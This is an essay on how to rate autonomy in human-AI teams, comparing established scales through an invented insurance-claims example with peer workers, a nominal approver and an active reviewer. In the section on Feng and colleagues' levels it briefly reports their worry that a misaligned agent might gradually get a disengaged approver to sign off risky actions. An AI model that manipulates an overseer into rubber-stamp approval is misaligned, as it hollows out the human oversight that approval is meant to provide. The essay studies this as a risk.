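# Rating autonomy in human-AI teams where people work as peers or routinely defer

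## Peers, supervisors and what is being rated

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous machines that work interdependently towards a shared goal, each in a distinct role. Engineers have mostly rated a machine's autonomy by how little a human supervisor still has to do. This is easy enough to judge when one person watches one machine, but much harder in a team where nobody really supervises. In some of these teams, people do part of the work beside the machines and have no say over what the machines decide. In others, a person must formally approve every decision and nearly always does.

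Rating either kind of team takes some vocabulary, and researchers disagree about several of the words.

### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation is an older idea than autonomy. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz quote a definition under which a machine automates a function when it wholly or partly replaces the human operator who used to perform it. A toaster does this, but it runs for the same time whatever bread is in it. A toaster that stopped when it sensed the bread was brown enough would have a little autonomy, because it would respond to a change in its surroundings.

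Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish automation from autonomy by who sets the conditions of the work. An automated system may have some latitude within its task, but its designer or operator has fixed beforehand where and when it runs. An autonomous one can make decisions independently of human control, cope with situations nobody designed it for and, to some extent, direct its own actions. They compare an autopilot with a drone that replaces a human wingman. A pilot treats the autopilot as part of the plane's controls but would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission beside the drone, although the pilot's life depends on the decisions of both. Lyons and colleagues concede that, since all machines run on algorithms, the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". If they are right, a rating has to rest on what the agent does and who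 can interfere, rather than on what kind of machine it is.

Definitions of autonomy fall roughly into two families, which Goodrich and colleagues present side by side. One family treats autonomy as a property of the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues, for example, require the machine to be self-sufficient (able to take care of itself) and self-directed (free from outside control), and Barber and Martin's definition also requires that no other agent intervene. The other family treats autonomy as a relation between the machine and somebody it is autonomous from.

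Goodrich and colleagues offer a measure of their own that belongs with the first family. Take every course of events that a robot's algorithm can bring about within a time limit, and call that set its behaviour potential, BP. The courses that pass through a goal state form its success potential, SP. Then

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|,

where the bars stand for the size of a set. A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds and never needs help. So does a thermostat that only has to keep a room at or below a given temperature, provided that the air conditioner is strong enough and has enough time. The thermostat therefore scores 1 while having almost nothing to decide. Needing no help and having a lot of discretion are different things, and the word "autonomy" covers both.

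On the relational view, a rating has to name the other party and the task. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* attributes a version of this view to the philosopher and cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In his version, an agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent for that task, though it may be for other tasks. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee report on AI in military teams, reduces the matter to two questions taken from work by Caldwell and Onken: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A person who may act only when ordered to has low autonomy for that action. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into "safe mode" when its sensors detect trouble has high autonomy for protecting itself, whatever the ground crew controls at other times.

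Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and can step in. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe operators who set a computer's initial conditions, monitor it, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. Their examples include power plants and modern aircraft. They add that such a system can never close completely, because the supervisor must remain able to set subgoals. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Verplank had earlier devised the ten-level scale from which many later ratings derive. The supervisor oversees the process, and no one rates the supervisor's own autonomy.

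### What counts as a human-autonomy team

Research on human-AI teams treats the person as part of the system. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020) reviews 76 empirical studies of such teams. (Later writers cite it under the name of another of its authors, Tom O'Neill.) Each study had to involve at least two members working interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one autonomous agent with its own role and some degree of agency, meaning self-directed behaviour.

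O'Neill sets out the full, more demanding definition for a general audience in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*. Members must be interdependent in both activity and outcomes. The team must recognise each person and agent as a unique member with a distinct role, and all members must strive for the goal as a collective. O'Neill also specifies that the "autonomy" in the name refers to the autonomous agent, so the name does not describe how independent the team is.

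This definition sets an entry threshold but does not provide a scale, and the threshold itself is imprecise. O'Neill's slides require a "degree of agency", while those of a co-author, McNeese, *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, require a significant degree. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) object to the term itself because "autonomy" could mean the human's autonomy, the technical agent's, or the degree of autonomy in their relationship. They also think the review focuses too much on what the technology can do and too little on the mutual support that makes a group a team.

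The 76 studies are less useful for rating than one might expect from so many. By O'Neill's count, 70 measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust, 23 situational awareness (knowing what is going on around one), 15 coordination and 6 shared mental models. None of these, the most common outcomes, is a measure of who made the decisions. O'Neill reports that more autonomous agents tended to go with better results, and that human-autonomy teams tended to do worse than all-human ones. But the research took place almost entirely in laboratories, with student teams formed for the study and low-stakes simulated tasks. The studies also did not always establish whether the people saw the agent as a team member. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that the field has since moved towards applied settings. Researchers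 still examined performance most often, followed by trust.

The definition of a team does not specify who is in charge. The National Academies committee states that "control structure is independent of the team concept", and rejects the assumption that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in authority. It also reports general agreement that the human should be in charge, partly because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they are engaged. That agreement is about how to build teams, and it leaves open how to describe a team in which the human is not in charge.

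Scholtz, in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, distinguishes five roles that a person can have towards a robot: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. The teammate may give the robot commands that adjust its work to the situation, but not ones that change the plan. Scholtz adds that "peers" does not mean equals and that ultimate control stays with the user, in a passage reproduced in Open Roboethics' *A Short Glossary of Terms and Concepts in Human-Robot Interaction and Robotics*. The peers who complicate a rating have less power than Scholtz's peers. They do part of the work but have no authority over the other members' decisions, where authority is the recognised right to make, change or stop a decision.

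### An invented example: 1,000 insurance claims

In this hypothetical example, two people and four AI agents decide 1,000 insurance claims. They could do the work in three ways.

In arrangement A, the two people are peers. One inspects damage and the other interviews claimants. The agents set prices, screen for fraud and decide payment, and neither person can change a decision. The agents pay 680 of the 720 claims in which the inspector confirms damage, and 20 of the other 280.

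In arrangement B, the agents recommend paying 700 claims and refusing 300, but a person must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. This person reverses 14 of the 700 and 6 of the 300, and approves the rest. They are a nominal approver, someone whose approval is formally required but who nearly always accepts what the agents propose.

Arrangement C, included for comparison, has the same rules and agent recommendations as B, but the person reviews actively and reverses 84 of the 700 and 36 of the 300.

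| | A: peers | B: nominal approver | C: active reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person change a payment decision? | No | Yes, any of them | Yes, any of them |
| Agents' decisions or recommendations | Pay 700, refuse 300 | Pay 700, refuse 300 | Pay 700, refuse 300 |
| Reversals by a person | 0 | 20 (2%) | 120 (12%) |
| Final payments | 700 | 692 | 652 |

I think A is a team because its members' work is interdependent. A single payment decision can draw on the inspection, the interview, the price and the fraud screen together. The National Academies committee does not count people as a team if they each report separately to a superior officer and each get individual orders back. The inspector and the interviewer do seem to report to the agents, but I think the officer's informants fall short of being a team because they lack interdependence.

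The agents in A also give no orders. The doubt is still useful because it shows what calling A a team depends on. If the agents would have decided every claim the same way without the two reports, the people would not be part of the team.

### Whose independence?

A rating of any of these arrangements could refer to team autonomy or to agents' autonomy. Team autonomy is the degree to which the whole team, including its human members, acts without outside intervention. Agents' autonomy is the degree to which the AI members decide how to pursue a given goal without intervention by the human members.

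For a machine on its own, independence from outsiders and independence from people are the same, because everyone who could intervene is outside the machine. They differ once a person joins the unit being rated, because that person's interventions come from inside it. When the approver in B turns a refusal into a payment, the approver overrules the agents as a member of the team, so the team itself has not been overruled.

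In the example, no outsider intervenes in any of the 1,000 claims, so team autonomy is equally high in all three arrangements. The agents' autonomy differs, because all 1,000 of their decisions stand in A, 980 in B and 880 in C. Conversely, if head office reopened 200 of the claims in A and decided them again, team autonomy would drop, but the agents would be as free of the inspector and the interviewer as before.

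A team's self-sufficiency can also differ from that of its agents. Goodrich and colleagues point out that agents working together can succeed where none of them could alone. If the agents in A cannot establish damage without the inspector, they are not autonomous from the inspector for that task on Castelfranchi's test, even though they are for the decision to pay. The team includes the inspector, so it needs no outside help with either task.

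A rating of team autonomy therefore means little until someone defines who belongs to the team. If the organisation moved the approver in B to a separate compliance department, on paper only, the 20 reversals would count as interventions from outside. The team's score would fall although nobody had done anything differently. An organisation that wanted a higher score could instead list an outside approver as a member of the team.

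Even a team with the highest score for team autonomy would not be fully independent. Lyons and colleagues note that organisations set the overall objectives of their teams, and the researchers expect the same to hold for human-autonomy teams. In A, B and C, the insurer writes the policies and the team can decide how to apply them.

Research on all-human groups gives some reason to not only define but also rate individual and group autonomy separately. Langfred (2000) studied a large sample of work groups in two organisations and found that the two had opposite relations to cohesiveness. A single score combining them could have hidden both effects. These data cannot show whether something similar holds when some group members are machines.

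Agents' autonomy is the harder of the two to score. The agents in A rank highest if we count reversals, since no person changed any of their decisions. Yet they paid 94% of the claims in which the inspector had confirmed damage and 7% of the others, which suggests that the inspector had considerable influence despite having no authority. In B, a person has authority over every claim and changed one in fifty. That person may have approved the other 980 out of deference, which means accepting a proposal because the agent made it, whether or not it is right. They may equally have read the claims carefully and found little to correct. We therefore can't rank the two arrangements by asking how much a supervisor still does.

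## Why existing autonomy scales assume a human in charge

Most autonomy scales describe one machine and one person who gives it work, receives its reports and can stop it. Engineers designed the oldest scales for that situation. Later authors divided the machine's job into functions, added measures of difficulty or renamed the person's role, but the person usually kept some power over the machine's decisions. On paper, this suits arrangement B, where a person must approve every insurance claim, but it does not suit arrangement A, where the inspector and the interviewer have no such power.

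### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They did not think anyone could yet build a robot that would do such work alone. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount, they suggested two ways around this. One was supervisory control. The other was to give the computer only part of the job, and for this they drew up a list of levels. The list became famous, mostly in a condensed form:

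| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and must then inform the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
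| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person |

To use the scale, a rater picks a single decision, notes who proposes, approves, acts and reports, and converts that to a number from 1 to 10. The scale is limited to one decision because the original table, according to its title, covered only "a single elemental decisive step". That table ran to three pages, with the human's functions in one column, the computer's in another, and arrows showing which steps depended on which.

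The decision to pay a claim in B is a clear case of level 5, because the agents' recommendation takes effect once the person approves it.

In A the same decision is at level 7 or higher, because the agents act without approval and nobody can veto. It is at level 7 if the agents always notify the inspector and the interviewer afterwards, and at level 8 if they do so only on request. The insurer could raise or lower the rating by changing the notification settings, while the same people and agents went on doing the same work.

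Level 10 describes A poorly in any case, since the agents' payments largely followed the inspector's findings. The inspection is also a separate step, at level 1 because the inspector judges the damage without help. The team has one step at level 1 and another somewhere between 7 and 10, and the scale has no rule for combining them. Averaging would not help, since the numbers only give the order of the levels.

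Johnson and colleagues explain why the original ten-level table has no place for a peer. In it, only the human can request options, and only the computer tells the other party what it did. They infer that the human is a supervisor who starts the activity and has an implied duty to monitor it. In A, the inspector informs the agents and they choose what to do, but none of the ten levels covers a person who gives a machine information and has no say in how it is used.

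### A level for each function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system receives a separate rating for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

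This works better for A. People acquire much of the information, so that function gets a low rating. The agents price the claims, screen them for fraud, decide whether to pay and, we assume, issue the payments, so the other three ratings are high. If the agents in B collect the evidence themselves, B's ratings are high for acquiring and analysing information, intermediate for choosing an action and high for carrying it out. The ratings now differ where the arrangements do, and the inspector's work at least affects them.

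However, the four ratings do not show whether the functions depend on each other. Suppose the agents in A stopped reading the inspector's reports and decided every claim from the price and the fraud screen. A person would still be acquiring information and the agents would still be doing the rest, so all four ratings would stay the same. But by the test in the first section, the inspector would no longer be part of the team. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that dividing automation into four types brings out the differences between functions but leaves out how the parties depend on one another.

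The model also assumes a human operator. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and that it can place new coordination demands on the operator. A designer who follows this advice will think about what the operator needs to understand and handle the automation. In A, it would be more useful to ask what the agents need from the people.

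### Difficulty and human independence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a working group whose framework rates how hard a machine's job is as well as how much help it needs. A thermostat would no longer get the highest rating, because its job is simple. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes metrics along three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. Together they give what the framework calls contextual autonomous capability. The group intended the framework for many kinds of unmanned systems, including those used in the military, homeland security and manufacturing.

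ALFUS defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve the goals that its human operators assign to it. Its third axis, human independence, therefore concerns how much the system needs those operators. In A and B the agents handle the same claims for the same insurer, so the mission and the environment are roughly equal, and any difference in autonomy must come mostly from human independence.

Here the answer depends on whether one counts every contact between a person and the agents or just interventions in the agents' decisions. If the inspector and the interviewer each report on every claim, A has 2,000 contacts per 1,000 claims and B has 1,000, one for each approval. By that count, the agents in A would be less independent of humans than those in B, even though nobody in A can overrule them. Counting interventions reverses the order, because A has none and B has 20.

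For a remotely operated vehicle, the two counts would usually move together, because the person who talks to the vehicle also controls it. They diverge in A because people give the agents information without controlling them. A rater could still use the human-independence axis for such a team, but would first have to decide whether receiving help and receiving orders both count against independence.

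Some people in aviation reject the idea of degrees of autonomy. A commentary in eVTOL News argues that an actor performs a given task either autonomously or under supervision. On this view, the agents pay claims autonomously in A and under supervision in B. This captures the difference in authority, but B would count as supervised even if the person approved all 1,000 recommendations unread.

### Cooperation and collaboration in aviation

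The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale that looks more promising for teams, because one of its levels is called human-AI teaming. The scale, in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024), has three levels with two parts each. At level 1 the AI assists a person, either by supporting their perception and analysis (1A) or by helping them decide (1B). Level 2 is teaming, divided into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At level 3 the AI decides and acts largely by itself, either with a person it can alert (3A) or with no supervision (3B).

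EASA distinguishes cooperation from collaboration more precisely than everyday usage does. In cooperation, the AI helps the user achieve the user's own goal, under a division of tasks fixed in advance. The two do not need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, they work together towards a shared goal, communicate about the situation, and can change their strategy and the division of tasks as they go.

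EASA also considers how much authority the end user has. The user has full authority at level 1 and in cooperation, and partial authority in collaboration, where they supervise decisions that the AI takes and implements. At level 3A, the user has authority only when the AI raises an alert, and at 3B they have none. The scale therefore depends on both how the person and the AI work together and how much authority the person keeps. EASA expects the two to change together, with human authority falling as the level rises.

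In A, the people and the agents pursue a shared goal, and each claim may need both. This resembles collaboration, although A would also need some way to change the division of tasks to qualify fully. But neither person has even partial authority over a payment, so judged by authority, A belongs at 3B, which has no role for people who contribute to the work. The concept paper's guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so a designer who classified A as 3B would also find no details there on how the agents should work with the inspector.

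B has the opposite problem. The person makes the formal decision and the agents support it, so B is rated 1B, or perhaps 2A if the agents also issue the payments. A system whose recommendations prevail 98% of the time can therefore be placed at the second-lowest of six levels. The rating accurately describes who holds the authority, which a regulator has good reason to care about, but it doesn't measure how much the person contributes.

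### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person instead of the machine. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement, and they set out five levels by the user's role:

- An operator (L1) plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help.
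- A collaborator (L2) plans and works alongside the agent, often with each on separate tasks.
- A consultant (L3) gives expertise and preferences to an agent that does most of the planning and execution.
- An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
- An observer (L5) can read logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

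Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would behave at each level when given the same request for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

In the collaborator version, the user lets the agent read and summarise reports but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and the two work in parallel. This sounds much like A, where the inspector looks at damage while the agents set prices. But here the user can see all of the agent's work and modify it freely. If the agent starts searching in circles or inventing references, the user can take over its work at any time. Feng and colleagues list this transfer of control among the features an L2 agent must have.

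A collaborator in this sense is a supervisor who also does some of the work. The inspector in A can't edit a price or take over a payment decision, so the inspector is a peer but not a collaborator.

The remaining roles don't fit the inspector either. The inspector can't direct the whole workflow as an operator does, or refuse permission as an approver can. A consultant comes fairly close, since the inspector contributes expertise, but a consultant can also pause the agent and ask it to change earlier work. An observer can't provide input, whereas the inspector does so on every claim. An observer also has an off-switch that the inspector lacks.

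The inspector may not even be a user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, which in A is the insurer, or arguably the claimant. If an agent asks the inspector to look at a damaged roof, the agent is requesting the service. The framework allows one AI agent to be the user of another, but the service provider is always an agent, so there is no level for a person who works at an agent's request.

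A rater could avoid this by treating the insurer as the user. If the insurer only reads the logs and can switch the agents off, the rating is L5. The insurer can use that rating, but the rater could reach it without knowing that the inspector and the interviewer exist.

B fits more easily, though not perfectly. The name suggests L4, but Feng and colleagues also list approval before actions as one of the controls for L1, and their example of low autonomy is a capable agent that has to consult its user before every action. The agents in B need permission for all 1,000 decisions. However, they do the assessing themselves and leave the person to say yes or no, which supports L4.

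"Approver" then describes the role that the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person does in it. Feng and colleagues, for instance, classify Devin (a commercial software-engineering agent) as L4, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. Such sources can show when a product asks for permission, but not how carefully its customers read before they give it.

Feng and colleagues recognize this problem. They list as an open question how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and they worry that a misaligned agent might gradually get a disengaged user to approve risky actions. They also note that an L5 agent that can earn money alone and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval carry similar risks. If that's right, the two highest levels can become nearly equivalent in practice without any change in the design. Even so,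 an L4 agent whose approver had stopped reading would stay at L4 on their scale. Their proposed autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, would have the same limitation. The tests they suggest for assigning a level would share it to some extent, since they measure how much involvement an agent needs to succeed, and a person may give more or less than that.

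These are the ratings that the two arrangements receive:

| Scale | What the rater has to know | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Who proposes, approves, acts and reports in one decision | 7 to 10 for payment, 1 for inspection, no combined level | 5 |
| Four functions | How automatic each function is | Low for acquiring information, high for the rest | Intermediate for choosing an action, high for the rest |
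| ALFUS, human-independence axis | How much the agents rely on humans | Below B if contacts count, above B if interventions count | The reverse |
| EASA levels | How the parties work together, and the person's authority | Close to 2B by the work, 3B by authority | 1B or 2A |
| Five user roles | The role designed for the user | No role for the inspector or interviewer; observer for the insurer | Approver (L4) |

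Arrangement C, in which the reviewer reverses 120 recommendations instead of 20, gets the same result as B on four of the five scales. ALFUS could distinguish the two, but only if the evaluators chose to count reversals.

### The case against levels

The best-known critics of autonomy levels objected to them for other reasons. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* in 2012. Its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the Defense Department had paid for, and concluded that they did not help much with design and were even counterproductive.

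The task force understood Sheridan's taxonomy of levels as a way to describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. The military services had made it into a roadmap, as if a vehicle operated at one level throughout and each level were the next engineering goal. A single level can't describe a vehicle for a whole mission, because a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each may have a different split between people and computers that changes along the way.

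The task force also thought that the roadmaps led engineers to focus on the computer and neglect its collaboration with the operator. The resulting systems had gaps that additional people had to fill. The Board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. A commander who knew only that the aircraft had a high autonomy level would not know about those people.

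Instead of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers state which cognitive functions go to the human and which to the computer, for each phase of the mission and for everyone from the vehicle's pilot to the mission commander. Designers would then check for trade-offs, such as between optimal performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones. This would describe A better, because it would list the inspection alongside the payment decision. It would not produce a score, and the Board did not intend it to.

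The Board also assumed a human supervisor. It wanted commanders to understand that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree". In A, the insurer supervises in this sense, because it writes the policies and could presumably replace the agents, but no one on the team does.

Johnson and colleagues object to the levels themselves as well as to their misuse. They doubt, for example, that the levels are in the right order. The party that finds the options may hold most of the power if it can filter them and the other party has no independent way of knowing what they are, even though finding options seems to involve less autonomy than selecting one. In B, an approver who sees only the evidence the agents picked out has less control than "level 5" suggests.

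They also show that the same machine can get opposite ratings. A machine around level 6 may be entirely self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, because it can perform every part of the task, though only under a person's direction. The agents in B are much the same.

A machine's autonomy rating also depends on the size of its task. Some cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous for the whole course but fully autonomous for an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that nearly any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. A team like A could therefore raise its rating by choosing which task to report.

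Their alternative starts with interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other. They demonstrate it by redrawing one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, and the human in the new version still requests the options and approves the action. The approach should extend to peers, but this example doesn't show that it does.

### The defence of levels

Defenders of levels reply that designers need a way to think about partial automation, and that levels provide one. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, noted that engineers had traditionally assigned each task to either the human or the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved, so they would know what was going on and could step in. In a simulated control task, people did best under normal conditions when the computer carried out the chosen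 action, but they then had more trouble recovering when the automation failed. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

A designer could use findings like these, but they depend on which part of the task the computer took over, so they support rating each function separately more than using a single scale.

The argument resumed when David Kaber wrote the opening paper for a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and called for more fine-grained models. According to a reply by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he still defended levels as handy and as the best researchers could currently offer designers. He also cited the engineering body SAE, whose standard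 for driving automation has six levels, as evidence that practitioners find levels useful.

Wickens (2017) similarly argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. The model describes a trade-off in which more automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also tends to reduce awareness of the situation and worsen performance when the automation fails.

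Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent some twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, thought the trade-off did not apply to complex work. The main evidence for it was Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 studies, only four of which had used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators and examined the rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

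For routine performance, the five correlations were −0.816, 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the nuclear study, operators were more aware of the situation with more automation, contrary to the trade-off.

Five studies are not many, and the method ranks outcomes as different only if the difference is statistically significant, so some of the zeros may reflect small samples. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method and accepted that levels might yield valid predictions for simple work. Their evidence is a good reason not to rely on the trade-off for trained professionals in complex jobs, but it does not refute the trade-off.

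Experience in industry is just as mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had begun with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots. Several dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. SAE's levels have lasted, but the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both control the car's motion.

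Levels could still be useful for communication even if they predicted nothing. A new manager who hears that B is at level 5 learns that no payment goes out until a person has approved it, which is true and matters for audits and liability. The label misleads only if the manager also assumes that the person examined the claims. None of the five scales has an equally brief description of A, because the manager would need to know both that the agents have the final say and that they rely on the inspector to tell them what is damaged.

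## Measuring how the work is divided

Function allocation is the assignment of a job's subtasks to people and machines. Engineers usually do it while they are designing a system, but a rater can go through much the same steps with a team that is already at work:

1. Break the job into subtasks.
2. Record who performs each one.
3. Record who answers for the result, within the organisation or in law.

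Unlike the autonomy scales, this procedure doesn't require the team to have a supervisor. The record includes a line for the inspector in arrangement A, just as it does for the agents. The difficulties start with turning the record into a measure.

Designers also have to decide which tasks to give to people and which to automation. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods first compare what people and automation can do, and only then consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety.

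### Fitts's list and its critics

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It consists of 11 statements:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
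| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly and then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

The list later became known as MABA-MABA, from "men are better at, machines are better at". Designers who took it literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. In A, people would then also decide payment, because that takes judgement, but the insurer gave the decision to the agents. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for such cases, since they compared people only with "present-day" machines and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones might do. Machines have long since overtaken people at storing large amounts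 of information, which the list counted as a human advantage.

The list lasted anyway, and de Winter and Dodou (2011) try to explain why in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. They treat the list as a scientific theory of allocation decisions that people have already made. Its main claim would be that people automate a function when a machine does it better, and otherwise have no good reason to. De Winter and Dodou grant that the list leaves out motivation, cost, learning and much else. It also ignores tasks that both parties do equally well, or that neither does well. But they think any theory has to leave things out, and observe that more detailed allocation models tend to fit only narrow applications.

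This may be a fair defence of the list, but it doesn't help a rater much. A rater can't use a theory about why the insurer automated pricing to determine how much freedom the agents have when they set a price.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to any method that treats people and machines as substitutes for each other. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a count of who does what misses its real effects. Suppose the inspector in A used to decide claims too. The inspector could then rely on a few private notes and go back to a property if something seemed odd. Now that the agents decide, the inspector has to write down everything they might need, in a form they can use, without knowing which details will matter. The record lists "inspect damage" both before and after the change, even though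 the work has changed.

The objection seems stronger against predictions of how work will be divided than against descriptions of how it is divided now. A designer who expects the inspector's job to shrink by exactly the time payment decisions used to take will probably be wrong. A rater who records who does what today can still be right, but should not assume the subtasks have stayed the same when comparing that record with an older one.

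Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines get along. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to human engineering in general, which from the start tried to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them with. Other researchers have kept function allocation but broadened it. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between options. The 2024 paper counts trust and job design among the things at stake.

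### Who performs a function and who answers for it

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, propose measures that can bring out such trade-offs. They cover eight issues:

- Workload: how many actions the allocation demands of the person, and whether they pile up.
- Stability of the work environment: what share of those actions the person could not have predicted.
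- Mismatches between responsibility and authority: how many functions one party performs while another answers for them, and how much checking this causes.
- Incoherence: how far the allocation splits functions that belong together.
- Interruptions: how often the automation breaks into the person's other work.
- Boundary conditions: how long the automation operates in conditions it can't handle.
- Limits on adaptation: whether the allocation requires, say, careful planning from someone who has no time for it.
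- Mission performance: how well the whole team does, for example in fuel use or broken air traffic restrictions.

Pritchett's group tried the measures on a computer simulation of an airliner descending to land, with four ways of dividing the work between a pilot and the flight-deck automation. In the highly automated version, air traffic control sends its instructions straight to the plane's computer, which manages the flight path. The pilot still sets the flaps and landing gear and runs the checklists. The mostly automated version is similar, except that the pilot receives the instructions and enters them into the computer. In the mixed version, the pilot manages the descent and the automation manages the route. In the mostly manual version, the pilot manages both, and the autopilot only holds the heading, speed and rate of descent the pilot sets.

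| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a mismatch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Functions belonging wholly to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Pilot's actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The pilot had the most to do in the mixed version, which combined the monitoring that automation requires with much of the manual work. The difference in the amount of work between the highly automated and mostly manual versions was not statistically significant. This fits what Dekker and Woods would expect, since giving functions to the automation did not simply remove them from the pilot's work. But the pilot was also a computer model, so the result depends on the modellers' assumptions about how pilots behave.

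The mismatch measure matters most for teams like A and B. Here "authority" means only being assigned to carry out a function, and "responsibility" means being answerable for the outcome. When the automation steers from one waypoint to the next but the pilot answers for the route, the pilot has to check which waypoint is active, how far away it is and whether the plane is making progress towards it. These checks would be unnecessary if the same party performed the function and answered for it. A rater can count the mismatched functions on paper and the extra checks in a simulation or real operations.

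In counting mismatches, the group assumed that the autopilot was responsible for heading, speed and rate of descent because regulators had certified it for those basic tasks. If the pilot were responsible for these as well, the four versions would have 6, 5, 4 and 3 mismatches. The order would stay the same, but no version would be free of mismatches any more. The second count seems more realistic, because a machine can't really be responsible for anything.

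In the simulation, a pilot under pressure dropped the extra checks. This result reflects the modellers' assumptions, since they had mostly given monitoring a low priority, but it suggests how an approver could come to approve claims in name only. Suppose the insurer holds the approver in B responsible for all 1,000 decisions. The agents price the claims, screen them for fraud and work out the recommendations, so the approver answers for three functions that the agents perform. A conscientious approver would check all three on every claim, but one with a long queue would be tempted to skip the checks and press "approve". In 1985, the psychologist David Woods described a similar problem as a "responsibility-authority double-bind", in which people can only accept or override what the automation does.

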